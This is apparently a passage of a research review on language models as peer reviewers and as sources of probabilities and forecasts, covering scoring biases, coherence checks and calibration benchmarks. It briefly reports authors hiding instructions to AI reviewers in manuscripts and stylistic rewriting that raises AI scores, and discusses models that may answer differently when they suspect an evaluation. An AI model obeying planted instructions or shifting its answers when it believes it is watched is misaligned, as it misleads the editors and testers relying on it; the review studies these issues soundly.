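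Some of the remaining disagreement is about what matters in a paper. Li, Xiong and colleagues found that nearly all the models they tested devoted a smaller share of their criticisms to clarity than people did. For GPT-5.4 the difference was 15 percentage points. In Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's study, models more often criticized missing comparisons with existing methods, while people more often criticized computing costs. A model with these priorities will rank a badly written but well-tested paper higher than most people would, which isn't necessarily a mistake.

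Akella and colleagues found that some models predicted later citations better than human reviewers did. GPT-OSS-120B's scores had a correlation of 0.21 with citations after five years, compared with 0.14 for human scores. But the papers appeared long before the model's training, so it may have learned which ones became well known. Its scores were also lower for disruptive papers, which later researchers cite instead of the earlier work that the papers built on. This correlation was −0.21 for the model and −0.09 for human reviewers. An editor who relied on the model to find influential work might therefore miss more disruptive papers than one who relied on human reviewers.

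### GPT-5 Pro against paid evaluators in social science

Nearly all of this evidence comes from machine-learning conferences. *Just Ask the Model* instead uses economics and social-science papers from The Unjournal, an organisation that pays experts to evaluate working papers and publishes their reports. Evaluators rate each paper on seven criteria, using a percentile from 0 to 100 that compares it with serious recent research in the same area. They also give a 90% credible interval for each rating, a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

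GPT-5 Pro received the same guidelines as the evaluators and had to write an assessment of about 1,000 words before giving any numbers. On the 45 papers that both rated, its overall scores averaged 80.6, which was 6.4 points above the evaluators' average of 74.2. Its scores also covered too narrow a range, since it usually rated papers closer to the middle when the evaluators thought them very good or very bad.

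Its ranking was about as good as a human's. The rank correlation with the evaluators' average was 0.52. An average of two people is less erratic than one person, so the paper corrects for this and arrives at 0.44, compared with 0.43 between two evaluators. (A figure in the same paper gives 0.38 for the evaluators.)

The ordinary correlation, which also depends on how far apart the scores are, is less favourable to the model, at 0.34 for GPT-5 Pro and 0.57 between two evaluators. A few papers that the evaluators thought very poor and GPT-5 Pro rated much higher may explain the difference. With 45 papers, the interval for the model's rank correlation runs from 0.26 to 0.70, so neither comparison is precise.

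The bias also varied between criteria. GPT-5 Pro's ratings were 9.6 points higher than the evaluators' for logic and communication, but 17 points lower for open science, such as sharing data and code. Subtracting the overall bias of 6.4 points from all its ratings would move the open-science ratings even further from the evaluators'. The evaluators did not agree with each other about open science either (the correlation was −0.03), so it is hard to say which ratings were right.

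The evaluators' credible intervals often spanned 20 to 40 points. GPT-5 Pro's were narrower, although its rating of a typical paper differed from the evaluators' average by 10.3 points, about as much as two evaluators differed from each other (11.0). By that measure, there was no good reason for its intervals to be narrower. Nobody can directly check how often such intervals contain a paper's true percentile, because no later event reveals it.

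The Unjournal chose these papers because it considered them important, so the results may not hold for ordinary submissions. Its evaluations are also public, so the model may have seen some of them in training.

### The same research in different words

A model's score can also change when only the paper's writing style changes. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, ranging from very poor to very good, and asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to rewrite them while keeping the methods, results and meaning the same. Each rewrite changed one aspect of the style in one of two directions, for instance by stressing the method's novelty or by describing it more cautiously. Five AI reviewers, including GPT-5.5, then scored the originals and the rewrites.

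This table shows how much the overall score changed on average, across both rewriting models, all five reviewers and two review prompts:

| Aspect of the writing | Bolder or more elaborate | More cautious or plainer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
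| Signposting of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Technical formality | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Complexity of words and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

How strongly authors present their results affects the score much more than whether they use long words. Caution about novelty lowered scores more than boldness raised them, so an author who describes a contribution modestly may be at a disadvantage. Averaged over all six aspects, the cautious and plain versions scored about 0.3 to 0.4 points lower when Claude Sonnet 5 was the reviewer, but almost no lower when GPT-5.5 was.

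These average effects are fairly small. A stricter review prompt lowered scores by 1.36 points, several times the average effect of any change of style. But the largest single effect, from emphasising the evidence, was 0.93 points. That emphasis also changed the chance of at least a weak acceptance by 13 percentage points on average, which could decide whether many borderline papers are accepted.

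Applying all six bold changes together raised scores substantially when Opus 4.8 did the rewriting, but hardly at all when GPT-5.5 did. Papers with low initial scores tended to gain from rewriting, and papers with high ones tended to lose. Some of that would happen without any rewriting, because a score that is unusually low by chance will probably be higher the next time.

The rewriting may also have changed the science slightly. Software checked that citations, equations and code had survived, but the rewriting models could change captions, tables and the interpretation of results. They were instructed not to change the meaning, but the software didn't check this. A version that makes the evidence easier to see may deserve a slightly better score. Only models reviewed the rewrites, so the experiment can't show whether people would have reacted less.

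Li, Wang and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which a change of presentation raised AI scores, including *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) by Baumann, Pei, Koyejo and Hovy. Baumann and co-authors oppose using AI reviews that nobody has tested thoroughly. Some authors hide instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts. This considerably raises the scores that some models give, though Li, Xiong and colleagues found recent GPT models much more resistant.

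Sounding unsure that a method is new may lower a paper's score, but admitting its limitations probably doesn't. Guo deleted statements of limitations and negative results from 21 papers, and compared these versions with copies that had a similar amount of background text removed. If the admissions lowered the score, deleting them should have raised it. Instead, the average percentile fell by 1.1 points with two GPT models and by 1.4 with Claude Opus 5.5, though neither change was clearly different from zero.

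### Author names, institutions and fame

An AI reviewer's score may also reflect who wrote the paper rather than its quality. In *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*, Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang (2025) summarise an experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues on economics papers. Four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated 330 papers with the authors' names removed or replaced. According to the summary, the models favoured elite institutions, universities in the US and UK, and prominent male economists over prominent female ones. The summary doesn't give effect sizes and includes a note to double-check the details, so it is better used as a reason to test for this bias than as proof of it.

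Alharbi's multimodal audit, by contrast, found almost no effect of affiliation on scores. This may be because Alharbi changed only the affiliations, while Pataranutaporn and colleagues also attached the names of well-known economists. A model may have learned much more about a famous person's work than about the average paper from a famous university. The fields and models also differed, so this is a guess.

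Removing the authors' names before the model sees a paper may not be enough if the paper has been public for some time. In Guo's test, Claude Opus 5.5 saw only the titles of 60 decided ICLR 2026 papers. It named a first author for 27 of them, and all 27 names were correct. It recognised none of 20 invented titles, so it wasn't just guessing. It recognised only 2 of 30 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, which suggests that the problem mainly affects resubmitted papers and studies that test AI reviewers on old papers.

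In its reviews, Claude Opus 4.6 claimed to recognise 11 of the decided papers, and it accepted all 11, including three that the conference had rejected and one that the authors had withdrawn. Its record on similar papers suggested that it would accept about five. When Guo asked about the same papers separately, it recognised none of them. It also claimed to recognise 19 of the new submissions, all of which first appeared online months after its release. The model may have been more likely to claim recognition because it had scored a paper highly. Opus 5.5 accepted 5 of the 14 papers it claimed to recognise, exactly as many as expected.

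## Asking a model how likely a claim is to be true

A paper's score doesn't show how likely its main claim is to be true, so anyone who wants a model's estimate of that has to ask for a probability. The answer depends on the exact wording of the question, on the text the model has processed and partly on chance, so a single number from a casual question is unreliable.

### How to ask

The claim first needs a clear test of whether it is true. "A four-day week makes people more productive" is too vague, because it could refer to output per hour or to total output. A better version is "If a randomised trial with at least 50 firms compares a four-day week with a five-day week, it will find higher output per hour with four days." Without the "if", the claim would also be false if nobody ran the trial, so a low probability might only mean that the trial seemed unlikely to happen. If no study could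 settle the question, the claim should at least specify the size of the effect, the people it applies to and the measure.

The prompt should ask for a number from 0 to 100 and explain what the number refers to. The prompt in *BeliefScope* (2026), a test of how models revise their beliefs, defines 0 as rejecting the exact statement and accepting its opposite, and tells the model not to report how relevant or persuasive the evidence is instead. A number is better than a word such as "possible", which models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%, according to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026).

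The next step is to decide what evidence the model gets and to keep it the same every time. A probability based only on the abstract isn't comparable to one based on the full paper, the data and a web search. The prompt should leave out the user's opinion, because a sycophantic model might repeat it.

Each question should go into a new conversation, with any memory feature switched off. Otherwise the model can make its answer consistent with earlier ones.

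It helps to ask the question more than once, because a model's answers vary. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models five times for the probability of a diagnosis. The standard deviation between repeats averaged 9 percentage points for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and 11 points with minimal effort. Even an average of five answers would typically differ by chance from the model's long-run average by 4 or 5 points.

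Repeating a prompt can't show how its wording affects the answers, so the wording must be varied separately. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5 (high effort) how they would score its answers, the answers changed by 6 or 7 points, no more than between repeats of the same prompt. Telling it to reason in a Bayesian way changed them by 14 points. Llama 4 Scout's answers changed by 22 points or more under all three instructions.

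Some prompts also bias the answer. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) compared four prompts and chose one that encourages the model to "err on the side of caution and output moderate probabilities". A model that follows this advice will give probabilities closer to 50% than it otherwise would.

The report should include the spread of the answers as well as their mean. Suppose a model answers between 60% and 70% with one wording and between 40% and 50% with another. The overall mean might be 55%, a number the model never gave. Repeating each wording more times wouldn't close the gap between the two groups, so a reader needs the mean and range for each wording.

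### Checks that need no known answer

Nobody can compute a Brier score for a contested claim, because there is no agreed outcome to compare the probability with. But a model's probabilities for related claims should be coherent, meaning consistent with one another, and anyone can check this without knowing which claims are true.

| Check | Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A claim and its negation add up to 100% | 45% for "the effect is real" and 70% for "it is not the case that the effect is real" |
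| Conjunction | Two things together can't be likelier than either alone | 45% for "the effect is real" and 50% for "the effect is real and larger in women" |
| Deadline | The chance that an event has happened can't fall as the deadline gets later | 30% by 2030 and 25% by 2040 |
| New evidence | The probability changes as Bayes' rule requires | 30% before a successful replication and 45% after it, when the model's other answers require 63% |

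Acting on incoherent probabilities can guarantee a loss. Someone who treats 45% and 70% as fair prices will pay 45 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true, and 70 cents for one that pays a dollar if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the buyer loses 15 cents either way. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee from such bets. In their tests on stock returns, irrelevant details in the prompt could increase incoherence by an order of magnitude, which is a good reason to leave them out.

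The check on new evidence takes more questions. Suppose a model gives a claim 30%. It also says that a replication would succeed 80% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. After a successful replication, Bayes' rule gives

(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.63

On the log-odds scale, the replication adds ln(0.80/0.20), or 1.39, to a starting value of −0.85. If the model then answers 45%, its log-odds have risen by only 0.65, less than half the increase its own numbers imply.

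The order of these questions may affect the answers, so it is worth varying. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) varied the order for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. When the questions about the likelihood of the evidence came first, GPT-4o refused to answer until the prompt included an instruction not to worry about finding a specific source.

### Correcting a push towards "yes"

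If a model gives a claim 45% and its negation 70%, the total is 115%, so at least one answer is too high. A natural explanation is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with whatever statement is presented, which would raise both. The log-odds are −0.20 for the claim and 0.85 for the negation, and they add up to 0.65 when they should add up to 0. Subtracting half of the excess, about 0.32, from each gives −0.52 and 0.52, or 37% and 63%.

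This correction assumes that both answers were too high by the same amount in log-odds. If only the answer for the negation was too high, by the full 0.65, the original 45% was right. If only the answer for the claim was too high, the right answer would be 30%. So as long as neither answer was too low, the two answers only narrow the probability to between 30% and 45%.

The assumption that a model raises the probabilities of a claim and its negation equally did not hold in the most useful test of it. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) used 160 short texts, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. Sixty were medical abstracts without their conclusions, and the labels were that the abstract supported a "yes", a "no" or neither. Because one label in three is right, the probabilities for "the label is X" should average 33.3% and those for "the label is not X" should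 average 66.7%. If the assumption held, both averages would be too high by about the same amount. But Qwen3.8-27B's stated probabilities averaged 0.9 percentage points too high for the plain statements and 4.6 points too high for the negations. Those from Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, averaged 4.7 points too high for the plain statements and 0.7 points too high for the negations.

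A simpler correction averages the probability of the claim with 100% minus the probability of the negation. In the example this gives 37.5%, nearly the same as before. The two methods differ more near 0% or 100%. If the model answers 10% for the claim and 99% for its negation, the simple average is 5.5%, while the log-odds method gives 3.2%.

Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, tried the simple average on three small models that exchanged probabilities with copies of themselves over several rounds. Its Brier score was lower than the mean of the two wordings' scores. This must be so for any pair of answers that don't already add up to 100%, because the squared error of an average is smaller than the average of the two squared errors. But by the last round, the average beat the better wording for only one of the three models. Averaging therefore makes sense when nobody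 knows which wording gives better answers, as is usual with a contested claim.

Neither correction can remove a bias in favour of the claim itself. Suppose a model should answer 37%, but a bias towards the claim adds 1 to its log-odds. It will give the claim 62% and the negation 38%. These add up to 100%, so the answers pass the check and the correction changes nothing. Finding this bias requires known outcomes, or matched questions about different groups.

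### Negations and narrower claims

Freedman and Toni tested seven models on claims not known to be true or false. One was that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ. GPT-4o wrote the claims, and the researchers checked them by hand and kept 517. Each claim came with a negation, a narrower version and a broader version. Each model gave five answers per statement, and Freedman and Toni used the mean.

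The sum of the probabilities for a claim and its negation differed from 100% by more than 15 points in 46% of pairs for GPT-4o, 45% for GPT-4o mini and 91% for Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o gave the narrower version of a claim a lower probability than the original in only 66% of pairs, and the broader version a higher one in 74%. Telling the models to think step by step barely changed the average results.

Some of these failures are probably less serious than they look. Freedman and Toni counted a tie between a claim and its narrower version as a failure, and models that favour round numbers will often produce ties. If each answer varied by about 10 points, as Yamin and colleagues found with newer models, chance alone would make a perfectly coherent model miss 100% by more than 5 points in about 40% of pairs. The model would miss by more than 15 points in only 1% or 2%, though, so chance can't explain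 GPT-4o's 46%.

Newer models seem to do better on negations. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, found that GPT-5's probabilities for political events and their negations added up to almost exactly 100%. But the model sometimes rated two events both happening as more likely than one of them happening, which is impossible.

With its reasoning mode switched off, Qwen3.8-27B did less well in Li, He and Li's test. The probabilities it gave a statement and its negation should add up to 100%, but their sum was off by 12 points on average. Most sums were close to 100%, and only 12% were off by more than 10 points, but those errors were large. In 47 of the 480 pairs, the model gave both the statement and its negation more than 50%.

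The method of obtaining the probability mattered even more. Besides asking Qwen to state a number, Li, He and Li measured how likely its first word was to be "yes" or "no". These first-word probabilities were off by 29 points on average, in the opposite direction. In 196 pairs, the model was more likely to answer "no" than "yes" to both questions. Results from one method therefore may not hold for the other, even within the same model.

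A failed negation check may also reflect general sensitivity to wording. Imel and Qi tested this by rephrasing each claim without changing its meaning. In their three models, which have only 3 or 4 billion parameters, switching to the opposite claim caused a discrepancy two to ten times as large as rephrasing did. Li, He and Li had no such control, and Jev's answers to two wordings of the same negation differed by 6.0 points on average, about as much as its probabilities for a claim and its negation differed from a total of 100% (6.4 points).

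Jev's probabilities were least coherent for the statements it was unsure about. They were off by 14 points when it put a statement between 30% and 70%, but by only 2 points when it was at least 90% sure the statement was true or false. A model that passes the coherence check on easy facts may still fail it on contested questions, because those usually fall in the uncertain range.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee coherence. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that drawing more samples lowered a model's calibration error but increased the disagreement between its answers to equivalent wordings. Coherence doesn't guarantee good calibration or informative answers either. A model that answers 50% to every claim and every negation is perfectly consistent, but its answers don't help the user tell likely claims from unlikely ones.

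### Deadlines and bird families

In 2024 the Center for AI Safety released FiveThirtyNine, a forecasting bot built on GPT-4o and news searches, and described its forecasts as superhuman. A physicist asked it whether Iran would possess a nuclear weapon before a given year, and moved the year forward a decade at a time. The probability sometimes stayed the same or fell, and it was lower for 2090 than for 2080. The pattern was much the same when the question was whether Iran would *ever* have possessed one, which also counts weapons it later gave up.

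Chance may explain part of the inconsistency between deadlines. Five repeats of the 2090 question gave 30%, 30%, 40%, 40% and 60%, while five repeats for 2030 all gave between 30% and 33%, so a fair check should compare averages. The bot also rated a 100-metre world record below 7 seconds about ten times as likely as one below 8 seconds, even though anyone who beats 7 seconds also beats 8. Yet on the few questions where the physicist tried negations, the probabilities of a claim and its negation added up to within about 5 points of 100%, so passing one check is little evidence that a model will pass the others.

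*A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy* (DanRKAlex, July 2026) applied the same logic to birds. A genus can't contain more species than its family, and a family can't contain more than its order. The benchmark asked six models for the number of species at each level, in separate sessions. The models gave a middle estimate, a low one with a 10% chance that the true number was below it, and a high one with a 10% chance that the true number was above it.

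Only two answers strictly broke the rule, both from Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also sometimes treated a genus and its family as the same size, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 did not. *Testing whether LLMs know what they don't know*, an earlier account of the test by the same author, counted Sonnet 5 as both coherent and right in 22 of 28 cases and Opus 4.8 in 19. That difference could easily be due to chance.

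This result is encouraging, but it comes from an easy version of the check. Orders of birds are often many times larger than the genera within them, so even rough guesses are usually in the right sequence. The probabilities that an event happens by 2030 and by 2035 may differ by only a few percentage points, so a much smaller error can reverse them. The test also has only 54 questions per model, and its author doubts that the models fully understood what the outer estimates meant.

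### New evidence and bets

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, tested whether models update their probabilities as Bayes' rule requires. They gave each model some of a patient's measurements and obtained its probability that the patient had diabetes, then revealed the remaining measurements and got a second probability. They also asked the model how likely the new measurements were with and without diabetes, and used its answers to calculate what the second probability should have been.

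The mean squared gap between the actual and the calculated probability ranged from 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B (equivalent to a constant gap of 24 percentage points) to 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash (50 points). For every model except GPT-4o, the second probability predicted the diagnosis worse than the first, even though the model had more information by then.

A model could fail this test because it updates badly or because it can't estimate how likely a particular set of measurements is. The second explanation can't fully account for the failures, because the calculated probabilities were more accurate than the models' own, again except for GPT-4o. The method may have made the results look worse. The models often refused to state a probability, so Pal and colleagues used the likelihood of the model answering "T" or "F" instead. This resembles the method that made Qwen's probabilities so incoherent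 in Li, He and Li's study.

Pal and colleagues also had the models bet on open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They first obtained each model's own probability, then gave it the market's and asked it to bet. A model that gives an event a 60% probability should bet on it if the market's probability is 40%. Each model bet on the side its own probability favoured in at most 79% of cases, and the GPT models often did so in fewer than half. A model usually chose the same side when Pal and colleagues changed the goal it had to maximise, so the bets weren't random.

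One possible reason is that the prompt described the market as fair. A model could take that to mean the market's probability was right, in which case neither side would be a good bet. But the instructions also told the models to bet according to their beliefs, and most could bet correctly on a fair coin toss.

### Is the number a belief?

A language model can write "70%" because something in its processing represents the claim as fairly likely, or because people tend to write numbers like "70%" after such a question. The answer looks the same either way. In Li, He and Li's study, seven in ten of Qwen's 960 stated probabilities were either 5% or 95%, which suggests that the second explanation is partly right.

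Yamin and colleagues test whether a model's stated probabilities could be the beliefs of a rational agent that makes the same decisions, without trying to settle what the model really believes. They asked for the probability of a disease in one conversation and for a decision in another, where the model could diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 40% chance of heart disease, and half of them turn out to have it. If the 40% reflects all the model's information about the disease, its decisions can't separate the sick from the healthy within this group. So if it mostly diagnoses the sick ones, it must have used information that the 40% left out.

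Knowing the true diagnosis improved predictions of the model's decision in all 16 combinations of model and medical task, but by less than 5% in nine of them. The largest improvement was 23%, for DeepSeek R1 on the task involving feverish children. Random variation in the stated probability could account for part of the improvement, because a probability that changes by 9 points between repeats is an imprecise record of whatever drives the decision. A second test checked whether a higher stated probability made a diagnosis more likely, as it should. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort showed no significant violation of this on any task.

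The same models did worse on a purely mathematical check. The probability of a disease before a test result arrives should equal the average of the probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. The models' probabilities usually departed from this rule by much more than those of a statistical model trained on the patient data. The models whose decisions best matched their probabilities did not consistently follow the rule more closely.

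A model's stated probability can therefore help predict what the model will do, even if it isn't coherent enough to be a rational agent's belief. This holds fairly well for GPT-5's diagnoses, but not for the older GPT models' bets. Anyone who plans to let a model act on its probabilities should test its probabilities and actions together on the task in question.

A model's internal activity doesn't reveal coherent beliefs either. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes, small classifiers that estimate from this activity whether the model treats a statement as true. At most 0.2% of the pairs of statements satisfied all four of the study's conditions for coherence. Even a tiny miss on one condition counted as a failure, so this figure doesn't show how large the errors were.

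### Models that suspect a test

A model that thinks someone is testing it might give more cautious answers, or the answers it expects the tester to want. Firmament, a user of the forum LessWrong, asked several versions of Claude how likely it was that they were in an evaluation. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 answered around 70%, while Opus 4.6 and older versions answered about 20%. The models had access to memories of Firmament's earlier work with Claude. Testers are also more likely than ordinary users to ask this question, so 70% may be a reasonable answer. This informal report doesn't show how often these models suspect a test when someone asks about a scientific claim, or whether suspicion changes their answers.

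To test whether a model's stated probabilities change when it suspects an evaluation, one could present the same claims in two ways, once as a bare request for a probability and once as part of ordinary work, such as deciding which findings to include in a grant application. The evidence and the definition of each claim would have to be identical in both. After each answer, and not before, the tester would ask the model for the probability that it was being evaluated. If the work setting lowered both the suspicion and the stated probabilities over many claims, that would suggest that suspicion raises the probabilities, though the setting itself could also change the answers.

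A prompt can easily reveal that it is part of a study. Pal and colleagues' diabetes prompt, for example, described the patient as fictional and told the model to treat the task as a "research thought experiment", presumably to prevent refusals. Nobody knows whether the models would have updated differently if the prompt had presented the patient as real.

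## Finding out whether probabilities on contested questions are inflated

Suppose a model gives a 30% probability to a theory that most specialists reject. If only one in ten such theories turns out to be true, 30% is usually too high. But the estimate may be a defensible minority view based on a sensible weighing of the evidence, and it can't be checked against an outcome while the dispute lasts. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) treats it as a malign act to make a language model present papers from viXra, an archive popular with authors outside the scientific mainstream, as accepted science. As the paper acknowledges, those authors could object that some of their work may eventually turn out to be right.

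### One settled claim is not enough

Suppose a field has ten disputed claims, and decisive studies eventually show that one of them is true. Somebody who gave every claim 30% gets a Brier score of

(0.7² + 9 × 0.3²) / 10 = (0.49 + 0.81) / 10 = 0.13

and somebody who gave every claim 10% gets

(0.9² + 9 × 0.1²) / 10 = (0.81 + 0.09) / 10 = 0.09

Suppose researchers had settled only one of the ten claims. If it was the true one, the squared errors are 0.49 for the person who said 30% and 0.81 for the person who said 10%, so the inflated number looks better. If it was one of the nine false ones, the errors are 0.09 and 0.01, and 10% looks better. Even that is very weak evidence of inflation, because a claim turns out false 90% of the time if the right probability is 10% and 70% of the time if it is 30%, a ratio of only about 1.3.

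The ten results together are about 3.2 times as likely if the right probability was 10% as if it was the stated one, which is still weak evidence. Thirty claims with three true ones would give a ratio of about 33. This assumes the claims are independent, and disputed claims in one field often aren't. If they all rest on the same method, they may all turn out false together, and thirty of them may give only as much evidence as a few independent ones.

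### What can stand in for an outcome

Contested questions have no agreed answers to score a model against, so the nearest substitute is a set of similar questions that events or later studies have settled. With enough of them, a tester can compute a Brier score and see whether the model's probabilities run high or low. Applying the result to a contested claim assumes that the model handles both kinds of question alike. That is uncertain, because settled questions are unusual in having had a clear test that somebody thought was worth running.

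Base rates can show that a model's probabilities are too high on average, even before anyone knows which claims will survive replication. Suppose 10% of the new claims in some field survive, and a model gives a fair sample of 50 such claims an average probability of 35%. That average is too high. A base rate can't show that 35% is wrong for any particular claim, which may have better evidence than most. It also depends on the comparison group. Someone assessing a new experiment on telepathy could compare it with psychology experiments in general or with earlier experiments on telepathy, and would probably get very different base rates.

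A survey of experts shows how far a model's probabilities are from informed opinion. If nearly all specialists give a claim less than 10% and the model gives it 45%, the higher figure needs a good justification, though the survey can't rule out that there is one. The survey's result also depends on who counts as an expert, since people who have spent their careers on a disputed effect often believe in it more than researchers in neighbouring fields do. If the model agrees with the survey, that is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it seems, because models learn from what experts have written.

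Coherence checks don't require known outcomes or expert judgments. The simplest is the negation check, but current forecasting agents rarely fail such checks outright, according to FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves*. FutureSearch, a company that builds such agents, instead looks for combinations of forecasts that break no rule of probability but make no sense. Its example is an agent that gives an 8% chance to Russia invading a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance to Russia invading Austria. Together, these imply that if Russia invades another European country, there is about an 88% chance that it invades Austria.

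FutureSearch had a model repair inconsistent forecasts and measured how far it had to move the probabilities. Across nine agents, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.85). The agent built on Claude Opus 5 needed the smallest repairs (0.96 percentage points per question) and was the most accurate, while the one built on Claude Sonnet 5 needed the largest (2.04 points) and was the least accurate. The repairs improved all nine agents' Brier scores, though only four of the gains were statistically significant.

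Forecasts can be coherent and still wrong if they are all wrong in a coordinated way. FutureSearch argues that coordinating errors like this takes effort, which seems right for a large set of questions about the news. On a contested scientific question, however, members of a school of thought may already have done that work by writing thousands of pages in which the claim, the evidence and the replies to critics all fit together. A model that has learned from this literature could give coherent probabilities that are all much too high.

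### How calibrated are models on resolved questions?

FutureSearch has also built some of the largest tests on resolved questions. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes FutureSearch's Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2), a set of 1,417 yes-or-no questions about policy, court cases, wars, markets and similar matters. The questions date from October 2025 and had answers by the end of December. They are a subset of the 1,499 questions from *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026). The researchers dropped any question with ambiguous criteria, which makes the scores more reliable but removes the kind of question people argue about longest.

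The agents searched a frozen collection of web pages from the time of the questions, so they couldn't look up the answers. Their models could still have memorized the answers if the training data was recent enough. The comparison uses older models because Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data runs to January 2026, appeared to have done this.

Each model forecast the questions twice, once with its own research and once using only research summaries the team supplied. The typical calibration errors in this table are square roots of the published calibration figures, which measure the squared gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

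| Model | Brier score, own research | Typical calibration error | Brier score, supplied summaries | Typical calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 7 points | 0.153 | 12 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 11 points | 0.141 | 11 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 10 points | 0.156 | 16 points |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 5 points | 0.163 | 14 points |

The scores imply that about 27% of the events happened. They are also consistent with 73%, but that is unlikely for questions about whether something will happen within eleven weeks. All four models did better than someone who answered 27% every time, which would have scored about 0.20.

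The calibration errors don't show whether the probabilities were too high or too low, because squaring removes the sign. But Liptay and colleagues describe a "sag" in the agents' calibration curves, similar to that of human forecasters on Metaculus and prediction markets. A sagging curve normally means that events happened less often than the forecasts implied, so the agents' probabilities were probably too high overall, though usually not by much.

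Grok had the best calibration and the worst Brier score when it did its own research. A model can get this combination by keeping its probabilities close to the base rate.

The same model's calibration also changed with the evidence. When the models were given summaries instead of doing their own research, Grok's typical error rose from 5 to 14 points and GPT-5.4's from 10 to 16, while Gemini's stayed the same. A longer prompt with forecasting advice improved Gemini's Brier score from 0.141 to 0.129 on the same summaries, but Opus 4.6, doing its own research, scored 0.131 with either prompt.

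Newer models do better on the successor benchmark, BTF-3, which has 2,015 yes-or-no questions from spring 2026. FutureSearch reports Brier scores of 0.116 for Claude Opus 5, 0.130 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.137 for GPT-6 Astra at its low-effort setting. FutureSearch found that most of the questions on which Opus 5 outperformed the other models by the widest margin had a deadline, and that Opus 5 had correctly forecast "no". This suggests that the other models overestimated the chance of things happening on time. Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026, very close to the dates of the questions, but FutureSearch found no sign that the model had information about the outcomes.

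### An audit of Claude Opus 4.6's worst forecasts

Liptay and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 agent eight times on each of 200 difficult questions. On 89 of them, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. They could not tell how many of these forecasts were mistakes and how many were reasonable but followed by an unlikely outcome.

Human forecasting experts therefore audited the same agent's reasoning on 130 questions. These included roughly the worst 5% of its forecasts by score, and the 5% on which it did worst relative to a more accurate agent that FutureSearch had built. The more accurate agent had no access to the outcomes either, so the second group shows where a better forecast was possible without hindsight. The experts looked for errors that a human expert would be unlikely to make, and counted only those that Opus repeated in a second run. They found significant errors on 24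 of the 130 questions and thought most of the forecasts were high quality.

Liptay and colleagues describe two of the errors in detail, and Schwarz (2026), in *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, describes four more:

| Question from October 2025 | Opus 4.6's probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Will the Argentine peso lose at least 8% by the end of the year? | 85% | No (about 5%) |
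| Will Nigeria's university lecturers begin a new national strike of at least a week? | 72% | No |
| Will Brazil's lower house pass a bill on the circular economy? | 30% | Yes |
| Will New York's mayoral election draw more than 1.3 million ballots? | 25% | Yes (over 2 million) |
| Will the US or Venezuela confirm direct contact between their governments? | 10% | Yes |
| Will the UN Security Council adopt a ceasefire resolution without a US veto? | 8% | Yes |

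The strike forecast relied heavily on a threat from the union's president. The union had begun a two-week warning strike, and he said the next one "will be total and there will be no going back". But at the same press conference, he said the union would meet after the warning strike to decide what to do. Opus noted this during its research but left it out of its final reasoning. FutureSearch's better agent gave the strike a 30% probability, because talks had made progress on five of seven demands and the union usually gave the government several weeks' grace.

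In the turnout forecast, the probability contradicted the agent's calculation. The primary had drawn 1.1 million ballots, and general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many as primaries, which gives 1.34 million. Opus made this calculation, called the ratio unstable and answered 25%. Schwarz thinks it correctly worked out a conclusion and then backed away from it.

I think the calculation supported a weaker conclusion than Schwarz suggests, because 1.34 million is only 3% above the threshold. Given the unstable ratio, a forecast of about 55% or 60% would have been reasonable. Instability is a reason to move a forecast towards 50%, but Opus went below that, to 25%. It may have fallen back on the rule of thumb that most things people ask about don't happen. The audit lists this as a general failing, in which the agent makes a good forecast and then replaces it with a more conservative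 one.

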